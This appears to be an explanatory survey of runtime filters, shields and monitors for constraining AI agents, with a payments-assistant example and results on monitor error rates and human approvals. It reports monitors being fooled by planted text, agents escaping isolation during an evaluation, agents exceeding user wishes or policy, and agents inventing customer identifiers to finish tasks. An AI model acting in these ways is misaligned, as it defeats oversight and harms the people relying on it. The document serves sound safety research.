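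Violation budgets fail the requirement to judge runs individually. Whether an assistant causes at most five violations a month on average depends on all the months that might have happened, and a filter observes only the one that did. The filter could instead enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the budget is met, such as never more than five violations in any month. Schneider points out that this is always possible in principle, although the filter then blocks some acceptable runs or, in the extreme case, everything.

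Filters also cannot enforce some safety properties. "Pay every invoice within 30 days" is a safety property because once an invoice is unpaid on day 31, the violation cannot be undone. But a filter can only prevent steps that it controls, and it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, a filter could enforce it by halting the program.

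Execution monitors placed in series enforce all of their rules. This makes bans easier to combine than rewards, which can conflict when a designer adds them together. However, there may be very few actions that all the monitors permit.

Halting is a blunt instrument, and later work asked what more flexible filters could do. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can hold back an action and release it later, or insert an action of their own. They judged these by two requirements:

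- Soundness: whatever the program attempts, the actions that take effect obey the rule.
- Transparency: if the program's actions already obey the rule, the output is equivalent to what the program attempted.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Blocking everything is sound for any rule that permits doing nothing, and allowing everything is transparent.

Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The automaton can hold a payment back, let the program continue as if the payment had been sent, and release both actions once the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation arrives, the payment is never sent. Database transactions work similarly. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any rule under which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of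 its partial runs are, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and a program can check each partial run.

The method depends on the filter pretending that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a filter cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. The same problem arises with payments if the confirmation comes from the bank, since the bank will not confirm a payment it has not received.

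In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies the theory to language agents whose tool calls are irreversible. The filter must allow, block or replace each proposed action before it takes effect, and can't hold it for later. The transparency requirement also becomes stricter. If the agent's proposals obey the rule, each one must take effect unchanged as soon as the agent proposes it.

Ray's Theorem 1 covers any rule that at least one run satisfies. A filter of this kind can enforce the rule soundly and transparently if and only if

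- the rule is a safety property, and
- the filter's memory and tests are enough to recognise whether the actions so far are still acceptable.

To prove the first direction, suppose the two conditions hold. The filter keeps track of the actions so far and blocks exactly those next steps that would make the sequence unacceptable. It is sound because only such a step can break a safety property, and transparent because an obedient agent never proposes one. For the converse, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite run whose partial runs can all be continued into acceptable ones. A transparent filter must allow each step of this run, because the agent might be on one of the acceptable continuations. It therefore allows the whole forbidden run and is not sound.

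A filter has trouble enforcing the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed." When the agent proposes a payment, the filter must either allow it or block it. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money can't be recovered. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have paid and then confirmed, as the rule requires. An edit automaton avoids this choice by waiting, but that isn't possible when the payment is irreversible.

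When a filter cannot enforce a requirement, a designer can often find a safety property that achieves most of its purpose. For example, a filter can enforce the rule "Make no payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which limits the number of unconfirmed payments to one. If the business can get confirmation before it pays, the rule "Obtain confirmation before paying" leaves no payments unconfirmed.

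The condition on memory concerns practical rules such as daily caps, which require a running total for each recipient and day. Ray shows that richer memory makes the rules harder to analyse. No algorithm can determine in general whether a set of rules would ever block anything if the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up. An algorithm can determine this if the counters only go up and are tested separately against fixed limits, and such counters are enough for caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions.

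The theorem assumes that the filter has correct answers to factual questions. This is reasonable for "has this recipient reached the cap?" but not for "does this email contain personal data?", because there the filter needs a judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

### Building a shield

A filter can enforce a rule against paying unapproved suppliers without looking ahead, because the payment itself is the violation. For other rules, the filter has to act well before the violation. Shields, the filters that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced to reinforcement learning, calculate how early they need to act.

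Suppose the payments assistant must never let the company's account become overdrawn. On Tuesday morning the account holds $7,000. The bank will take a $2,000 loan instalment on Wednesday, and payroll will take between $3,000 and $4,000 on Friday. On Tuesday and Thursday the assistant may pay $1,000 invoices or wait.

The designer starts with the specification, which must be a safety property. Alshiekh and colleagues write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step", and convert them into an automaton that tracks whether the rule still holds. For the rule "never be overdrawn", the automaton needs only two states, "never overdrawn so far" and "overdrawn", and it cannot leave the second.

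The designer then needs an abstract model of the environment. The model can leave out anything that does not affect the rule, so it tracks only the day and the balance, not the suppliers' names. It need not be exact, but it must include everything the real environment might do. Payroll can therefore take any amount from $3,000 to $4,000, and the model does not assume that customers will pay in money during the week.

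The specification and the model together define a safety game between the assistant, which chooses when to pay, and the environment, which chooses everything else. The environment wins if the account is ever overdrawn. Solving the game means working backwards from defeat:

1. Mark every state with an overdrawn account as lost.
2. Mark Thursday evening as lost if the balance is below $4,000, because payroll may take that much.
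3. Mark Tuesday evening as lost if the balance is below $6,000, because after Wednesday's instalment less than $4,000 will be left, and waiting on Thursday will not bring it back.

No further states change, so the procedure ends. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the assistant can follow the rule whatever the environment does. In each of these states, the safe actions are those that keep the game inside the region. On Tuesday the shield lets the assistant pay one invoice, which leaves $6,000, and blocks the next payment.

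A simpler filter might block only a payment that would itself overdraw the account. It would allow the assistant to pay two invoices on Tuesday, leaving $5,000, and the instalment would reduce this to $3,000. Even if the filter then refused every invoice on Thursday, a payroll of $4,000 would overdraw the account on Friday. The filter could not block the payroll, because the assistant does not make that payment. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same argument with a car heading for a cliff. The shield has to slow the car while braking can still stop it before the edge. The winning region corresponds to the viability kernel, and Massiani and colleagues recommended applying a penalty at the edge of that kernel.

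A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check each action the agent proposes and replace the unsafe ones. Both kinds are designed to interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation of the specification. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the abstract model, not on the agent's complexity.

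### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however small the chance. This is too strict when every available action carries some risk, so researchers have looked for shields that limit the probability of a violation instead.

A common version, the δ-shield, compares the lowest risk achievable after an action with the lowest risk achievable before it. It allows the action if

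δ × (lowest risk after the action) ≤ lowest risk before the action

With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the risk. But the shield applies this limit separately at each step, so it allows four successive doublings that raise the risk from 1% to 16%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields do not guarantee any particular level of safety.

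A classical shield keeps every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. The paper also proves that no shield can always do both when safety is defined as a limit on probability.

A version of their example applies to the payments assistant. Suppose the next invoice is equally likely to come from supplier A or supplier B, paying either at once is certain to break the rule, and the owner accepts a 50% chance of a violation. An assistant that pays only A at once is within the limit, as is one that pays only B at once, so a shield that never interferes with safe agents must leave both alone. But when an invoice from A arrives, the shield cannot observe what the assistant would have done with one from B. It must therefore also leave alone an assistant that pays both suppliers at once, which always breaks the rule.

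The difficulty comes from sharing one limit between situations, as when the assistant became more careless with unfamiliar suppliers. A filter observes only the situation that occurred.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. For a pessimistic shield, they assume that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible in all the situations that did not occur. In their experiments, this shield permitted the same actions as a classical one. For an optimistic shield, they assume the safest possible behaviour in those situations. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. With a "saturated" shield, the risks are allocated beforehand, for example by reserving the whole risk allowance for supplier A. This shield keeps the risk within the limit, and permitting anything more would exceed that limit. The researchers work towards such shields by adding permitted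 actions one at a time, from logs or during operation. The resulting shields were safe and much more permissive than the alternatives, but they can need very large sets of recorded histories. The same limit usually allows many saturated shields, so somebody still has to decide where the agent may take risks.

### A filter for the payments assistant

In the original payments example, paying at once earns 10 with a 20% chance of breaking the rule, and verifying first earns 6. A shield whose model contains only the 20% figure has to block every immediate payment, since any of them might break the rule. The assistant then verifies every payment and earns 6.

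Now suppose the filter can tell which payments break the rule, for instance by looking up the payee in a current list of approved suppliers. The assistant still cannot tell, and proposes to pay every invoice at once. The filter lets 80% of the payments through, each earning 10, and blocks the rest, which earn 0:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

No payment that breaks the rule ever takes effect.

| Arrangement | Average reward per invoice | Executed violations per 1,000 invoices |
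|---|---|---|
| Pay everything at once, no oversight | 10 | 200 |
| Best policy with a budget of 0.05 | 7 | 50 |
| Verify everything | 6 | 0 |
| Pay at once, with the filter | 8 | 0 |
| Pay at once, with the filter, and verify blocked invoices | 9.2 | 0 |

The filter beats the best policy with a budget on both counts because it uses information about each invoice, whereas that policy was optimal only for an assistant that has to treat all invoices alike. Over 1,000 invoices, verifying everything gives up 4 on each, or 4,000 in total, to guard against 200 bad payments. The filter gives up 10 on each of those 200, or 2,000 in total, and leaves the other 800 alone. If more than 40% of the payments were bad, verifying everything would earn more than blocking the bad ones.

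In the last row, we assume that verifying a blocked invoice still earns 6. The result shows how much depends on what happens after a block. Ray proves that letting a filter substitute a safe action does not let it enforce any additional rules, but substitution can reduce the loss of useful work.

An assistant that could consult the same list would also earn 9.2 without any filter, by paying the good invoices at once and verifying the others. The owner might still want the filter, because its guarantee does not depend on how well the assistant has learned to use the list. (The filter also changes which proposals are worth making, and so what an assistant learns if it trains with the filter in place.)

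### What the guarantee depends on

The zero in the last two rows of the table holds for every payment and any policy the assistant might follow, but it depends on several things outside the assistant.

The rules must express what people want. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to send Alice a public summary of a confidential report, but only once. An early version of the rules required only that the text be public and the recipient be Alice, so the agent could have passed every check by sending her unrelated public text. The filter at the core of their system comes with machine-checked proofs, but they note that no filter can enforce a rule that was left out.

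Widening a permission later can also block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. In another of their examples, an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The system checks the permissions in order, starting with the one for B, and uses the first that fits. Suppose someone widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. The original permission for A is still unused, so the agent can delete A a second time. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check separately that a change is safe and that it preserves useful work. In a set of 51 changes that they wrote for testing, their checks approved all 21 that preserved the intended tasks and none of the 30 that did not.

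Having a language model write the formal rules does not remove the difficulty. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning, but they rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

A shield also needs a correct model. If the bank charges a $500 fee on Thursday night that the model doesn't include, the assistant that keeps exactly $4,000 for payroll can end up overdrawn even though the shield worked as designed. Allowing for more possibilities in the model reduces this risk, but each added possibility shrinks the winning region and blocks more payments.

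A filter must be able to observe the facts its rules depend on. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to records from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Each rule required some earlier approval or consent before a risky action. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The records did not include approvals, so the rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" flagged every transfer, and in the banking tasks the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Writing the rules in a more expressive logic cannot fix this, because the approvals would still be missing from the records.

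Recorded history helps only if attackers cannot forge it. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that checked where the agent had found a payee's details. A single line of planted text defeated a naive version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by accepting the details only from the specific lookup that should have produced them.

A filter also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks an action. This is easy for a payment filter, since a blocked payment leaves the account as it was. Ray's theorem assumes that a block never affects the outside world. Doing nothing is less safe for a car at speed, or for an agent that has moved half of a database to a new server when the filter stops it. Where a delay can break a rule, as with an invoice due today, the shield has to model waiting as an action and check whether it is safe.

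Finally, every action must pass through the filter, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. Schneider observes that a rule against sending messages works only if its writers know every way of sending one, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. The program must also be unable to alter the filter or its records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August. Payments that pass through a single bank interface are much easier to filter than the commands of an agent that can write and run programs.

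### Two filters for language agents

Current filters for language agents meet these conditions to different degrees. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which is designed for agents that act through a fixed set of tools, where complete mediation is easier. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of calls, such as "authenticate the customer before opening an order".

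In one of their examples, a developer writes that the agent may call the tool for order details only if

- it has already called the tool that identifies a user by email,
- that call succeeded,
- the user it identified owns the order, and
- the order exists.

As the model generates a tool call, Agent-C combines the proposed call with the history and the current contents of the database. It passes the result to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model try again and penalizes repeating the same mistake. It can intervene partway through a call with open models, but has to reject the call and ask for another with closed commercial models.

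Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In one case, a customer demands that a refund go to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. The agent's instructions prohibited this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund anyway. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. The table gives the overall results for two commercial models from 2025.

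| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The design should produce perfect compliance, because the filter and the test use the same rules. The rise in utility is more informative, but utility here counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, so some of the gain may come from agents that previously broke a rule to finish a task and now finish it without breaking any.

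A filter that reads tool calls is of little use when the call is "run this script". *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) first runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and intercepts its network traffic. From these it infers a series of simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", and checks them against the rules. If all of them pass, Tether applies the changes to the real file system, and otherwise it discards the copy.

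This is close to the edit automaton's method of pretending that an action has happened, and it works because the filter controls the files. Tether can also hold back a network request while it checks the rules, but nobody can take the request back once Tether has forwarded it.

Tether also records how sensitive each file is. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential list of servers into the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second because copying the list made the report confidential. It tracks sensitivity through any number of intermediate files. When it cannot determine whether information has passed from one file to another, it treats the information as having passed, which causes some false alarms.

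The researchers used the same rules for two collections of programming tasks, changing only the labels for sensitive files. Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it flagged 2.3% of harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other.

Tether does not cover two kinds of attack. The first kind involves systems that Tether does not trace, such as background programs and databases, though it can block all contact with them. The second kind breaks no rule about the flow of information and is harmful only because of what it means, such as, perhaps, a subtle error in a calculation. Tether's guarantee also depends on the operating system, the tracing software and the step that infers simple actions from low-level requests. The rules are written in the proof checker Lean, so the people who write them can prove, for example, that no permitted sequence sends anything to the network after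 reading a sensitive file, but such a proof is reliable only if Tether correctly infers what each command did.

### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

A filter that blocks every violation may still leave the agent unable to complete its task safely, an effect known as the "verifier tax". Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of safety methods for language agents, regard this as the most consequential finding in the literature.

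The evidence comes from a single experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, with and without a verifier that checked each proposed action against the rules. The same model served as both agent and verifier. When the verifier rejected an action, it explained why, and the agent could try again up to three times. For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals, but very few tasks ended both successfully and without a violation.

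| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one case, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test environment accepted this, and the agent completed the task. After a rejection, agents seldom found a permitted alternative, and in roughly 85% of cases they repeated themselves or stalled. Agents with verifiers used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens as those without.

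Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it rests on one study in a narrow domain. They list the finding as "enforcement reduces" safe success, but in the table safe success never falls with the verifier present and rises slightly in three of the four rows. They also attribute the result to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block, but Sah and colleagues observed invented identifiers just as readily in agents without a verifier. The 94.1% interception rate is also hard to reconcile with an audit that found invented identifiers in 93.7% of the same model's shop episodes. Either the rate leaves out most of these, or the audit also counted attempts that the verifier had blocked.

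The experiment also had an unusual rule that let the agent's last proposal through after three rejections. This happened in only 28 episodes, and counting them as failures barely changed the results.

A more cautious interpretation is that blocking actions does not give an agent an ability it lacks. These models could complete hardly any tasks within the rules, so blocking their violations left almost no completed tasks. Agent-C used the same benchmark with much stronger models and a solver in place of a language-model verifier, and safe completion was above 70%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which change mattered most, but they do show that filters do not all cause the same fixed loss of performance.

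If agents stall because they can't find a permitted next step, the filter could suggest one. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that does this for work governed by a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel. One of the paper's manuals requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights for journeys under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent trip when no economy seat is available. Agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

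Language models translate the manual into temporal logic and separate conditions on the details of each call. Other models generate test cases, and the translation is revised until it agrees with them. The researchers acknowledge that this agreement does not prove the translation correct. Software then turns the rules into a game, as for any shield, but in each state it marks both the calls that would make compliance impossible and the calls that bring the task nearer to completion. When MENTOR blocks a booking because the agent has not checked the distance, it also tells the agent to do so.

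Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks covering eight kinds of work. They report clearly better compliance with MENTOR than with other safeguards, and small open models with MENTOR complied more often than commercial models without it. Since MENTOR builds the shield once for each manual, it may be efficient for work that a company repeats many times. MENTOR still relies on a language model at run time to interpret requests and tool results written in ordinary language, so part of the check remains fallible.

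The requirement that the agent eventually make the booking looks like a liveness property, which no filter can enforce. MENTOR also treats "finish" as an action and blocks it until the booking has succeeded. This rule, "do not finish before booking", is a safety property, so a filter can enforce it. The agent can still check distances forever and never book a seat, but it cannot stop early and report that the job is done.

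## Monitors and human approvals that make mistakes

The payments filter blocked every violation because it could check each payee against a correct list. Many rules, such as one against emailing personal data to strangers, depend instead on a judgement that will sometimes be wrong.

### From a score to a ban

When applying a rule takes judgement, designers usually have a language model or a smaller classifier score each proposed action for how likely it is to break the rule. This monitor becomes part of a constraint only when somebody attaches a response to the score, such as blocking every action that scores 60 or more out of 100.

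Somebody also has to choose the threshold of 60. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of violating actions that get through) but raises the false-block rate (the share of permitted actions that the filter stops).

Claude Code's classifier shows how large the trade-off can be. It gives a quick first verdict, and if that verdict is to block, a slower second one can overturn it. Anthropic measured the effect on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

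| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both verdicts | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower verdict removes nearly all the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is rough because it is based on only 52 real cases (the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

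Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the slower verdict lets through about one more dangerous action and blocks about 810 fewer harmless ones. It is the better choice unless letting through one dangerous action is worse than blocking about 780 harmless ones. If one action in 100 is dangerous, that break-even point falls to about 77.

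By choosing the monitor's threshold, the designer therefore reintroduces a penalty weight, knowingly or not, even though nobody wrote one into the agent's reward. The weight also depends on what happens after the monitor blocks an action. In Claude Code, a false block usually means one retry. Anthropic notes that even a 0.4% false-block rate would be a serious problem if every false block ended the session.

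Forbidding exceptions does not avoid the trade-off. Claude Code now has "hard denies", which are categories of action that Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve, such as sending secrets to outsiders. But the classifier still has to recognise that an action would leak a secret before it can refuse it.

### The best trade-off a monitor can offer

Suppose a monitor labels each of the assistant's payments as high, medium or low risk, with these frequencies:

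| Label | Share of violating payments | Share of permitted payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Medium | 16% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Low | 4% | 75% | 0.05 |

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule for a decision like this uses only the ratio in the last column. Let x be whatever the monitor observes about an action, f₁(x) its probability among violating actions and f₀(x) its probability among permitted ones. For any limit on the miss rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks is to block when

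f₁(x) / f₀(x) > k

for some number k, and to toss a suitably weighted coin when the ratio equals k. The reason is easy to check in the table. A rule that blocked some medium-risk payments while letting high-risk ones through could swap some of the one for some of the other, keep the same miss rate and stop fewer permitted payments.

If one payment in five breaks the rule, as before, the results per 1,000 invoices are:

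| Payments blocked | Miss rate | False-block rate | Violations executed | Permitted payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 5% | 40 | 40 |
| High and half of medium | 12% | 15% | 24 | 120 |
| High and medium | 4% | 25% | 8 | 200 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 0 | 800 |

Blocking medium-risk payments as well as high-risk ones prevents 32 more violations but also stops 160 more permitted payments, five for each violation prevented. Preventing the last eight violations stops another 600 permitted payments, 75 for each. With this monitor, an owner who insists on no violations has to block every payment, and any other choice amounts to a violation budget. The half in the second row comes from a coin toss, for the same reason that the budgeted assistant needed a coin toss.

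Ray applies the theorem to agents and points out that no rule, panel of judges or software wrapper can improve on this frontier without new information. To isolate the effect of new information, Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from text returned by a tool. A judge that reads only the call cannot tell the two apart. When the judge also received the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108. More information improves the best possible test, but a particular judge may not use it.

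Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. When the testing company Apollo Research found synthetic attacks that Anthropic's classifier missed, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### How misses add up

An error rate for one action can look reassuring until the agent takes many. If every one of H steps is a violation and the monitor misses each independently with probability β, the chance of at least one miss is

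1 − (1 − β)^H

With a miss rate β of 2% and 50 violating steps, the chance of missing at least one violation is about 64%. If each of the 50 steps is instead a violation with probability q, independently of the others, qβ replaces β in the calculation. With q = 0.1, the chance falls to about 9.5%. A mediocre monitor therefore looks good when the agent rarely attempts anything forbidden, but may do badly with an agent that does so more often.

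Independence is a strong assumption here. If the monitor has a blind spot and the agent takes the same kind of action 50 times, the monitor may miss all 50 or none. For 50 violating steps and a 2% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss ranges from 2%, when the misses always come together, to 100%, when every session has exactly one. The expected number of misses is one in every case. A miss rate therefore does not distinguish these cases, which differ in the same way as the assistant that broke the rule once a month and the one that had a single terrible month.

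An owner who wants at most a 5% chance of missing any of 50 independent violating steps needs a monitor with a miss rate of about 0.1%. None of the monitors measured in this section has a miss rate close to that.

### Calibrating the threshold on past violations

These calculations treat the error rates as known, but somebody has to estimate them from examples. Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that allows for how few examples there are. It works as follows:

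1. Collect n past violations and let the monitor score each one.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, τ.
3. Multiply n + 1 by τ and round down to a whole number, k.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores, and block every action that scores at least that much.

With 99 past violations and a target of 5%, k is 5. A new violation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old ones, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below the fifth-lowest old one. This holds however the scores are distributed and however good or bad the monitor is. A monitor that gives random scores also misses at most 5% of violations, but it blocks about 95% of permitted actions.

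The argument requires the old and new violations to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Last year's forbidden payments may not be exchangeable with this year's if the company has changed its suppliers or its agent. Such certificates also weaken when somebody chooses inputs to mislead the monitor.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 5% is an average over all the sets of examples the owner might have collected, so the threshold actually chosen may have a higher or lower miss rate. With 99 examples, there is about a one in six chance that its true miss rate is above 7%. The certificate does not cover false blocks.

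With fewer than 19 examples and a 5% target, k is zero, so no score is low enough to serve as the threshold, and only blocking everything preserves the guarantee. To cover a whole session, Ray divides the permitted risk by the number of steps. A 5% risk over 50 steps becomes 0.1% per step, which requires at least 999 past violations. Calibrating on complete recorded sessions avoids this division, so 19 of them may be enough, but the recorded and new sessions must then be exchangeable as wholes.

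Ray tried the method on 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and safety classifiers. Each scored the same 132 items from the AgentDojo benchmark, 97 of them legitimate user tasks and 35 of them attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other.

At the 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything, because half of the 35 violations is fewer than the 19 needed for calibration. At 10%, k is 1, so the lowest-scoring violation in the calibration half sets the threshold, and a single violation that looks harmless can lower it. One of the better judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations at this target but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. At 20%, it missed about 14%, but the upper limit on this estimate was 26%, so Ray did not count the target as met. Of the 92 combinations of four targets and 23 judges, 24 blocked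 everything. In another 26, the upper limit on the estimated miss rate was within the target, and in the remaining 42, the estimate was within the target but its upper limit was not.

These tests are harder than real use in one respect, because the judges saw only short instructions, without the tool calls or history that a deployed filter might have. On a separate set of 60 tool calls with a 10% target, a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58% of permitted calls, while a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 3%. The blanket blocking in the main test mostly reflects a shortage of violations to learn from. That shortage is likely to be common, since presumably few companies have thousands of recorded violations.

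Vendors often describe a monitor by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random violation above a random permitted action. Across Ray's 23 judges, AUC ranged from 66% to 86%. Two monitors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold a customer needs, so Ray recommends stating both error rates at that threshold instead of AUC.

### What a second layer adds

If one monitor misses 10% of violations, an obvious remedy is to add another and block an action when either of them flags it. A violation then gets through only if both miss it. If both miss 10% but never the same ones, nothing gets through. If they always miss the same ones, 10% still gets through and the second monitor was a waste of money. With independent misses, the joint rate is 1%. For two monitors with the same miss rate β,

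joint miss rate = β² + φβ(1 − β)

where φ is the correlation between their misses.

False blocks accumulate when either monitor can stop an action. If each of two monitors stops 5% of permitted actions, together they stop between 5% and 10%, or 9.75% if their errors are independent. Designers can instead block an action only when both monitors flag it. Claude Code combines its two verdicts this way, which is why its false blocks fell and its misses rose.

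How much a second layer helps therefore depends on φ, and measurements with language models are discouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics:

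effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

This number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many such models a panel has. On 51 questions, all nine models were wrong at once, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by several percentage points.

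This experiment treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer to each question, and some of the questions were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible minority view. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes when the models instead chose the better of two responses. If two monitors of agents' actions were as correlated as these judges and each missed 10%, they would jointly miss about 4.5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

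Choosing monitors from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture, but also between models that are individually more accurate. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, compared 24 models as monitors of sabotaged code. The scores of competent monitors were much more correlated (0.58) than those of weak ones (0.18), and a panel's advantage over its best member shrank as its members improved. Some of the correlation between competent monitors is harmless, because it comes from detecting the same sabotage.

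Layers are more likely to fail independently when they use different information. For example, a misleading invoice can cause a model that reads it to make a mistake, but it does not change the payee list.

### People as a fallible layer

Many designers prefer a person as the second layer. A person's errors should be mostly unrelated to a classifier's, and a person knows things about the task that no software has recorded. Both advantages depend on the person examining the request.

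Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. An earlier post put the rate at 93%. The high rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no when a request is worth reading. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

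Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

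The published counts also show what the two layers would achieve together:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. With both layers, each able to veto a command, 110 would have got through, or 10.4%. The gain is tiny mainly because the testers caught so little. Even if the two layers' errors had been completely independent, the joint miss rate would still have been 9.5%.

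Anthropic sells the classifier and ran this study while preparing to make it the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

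The same weakness appears in incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

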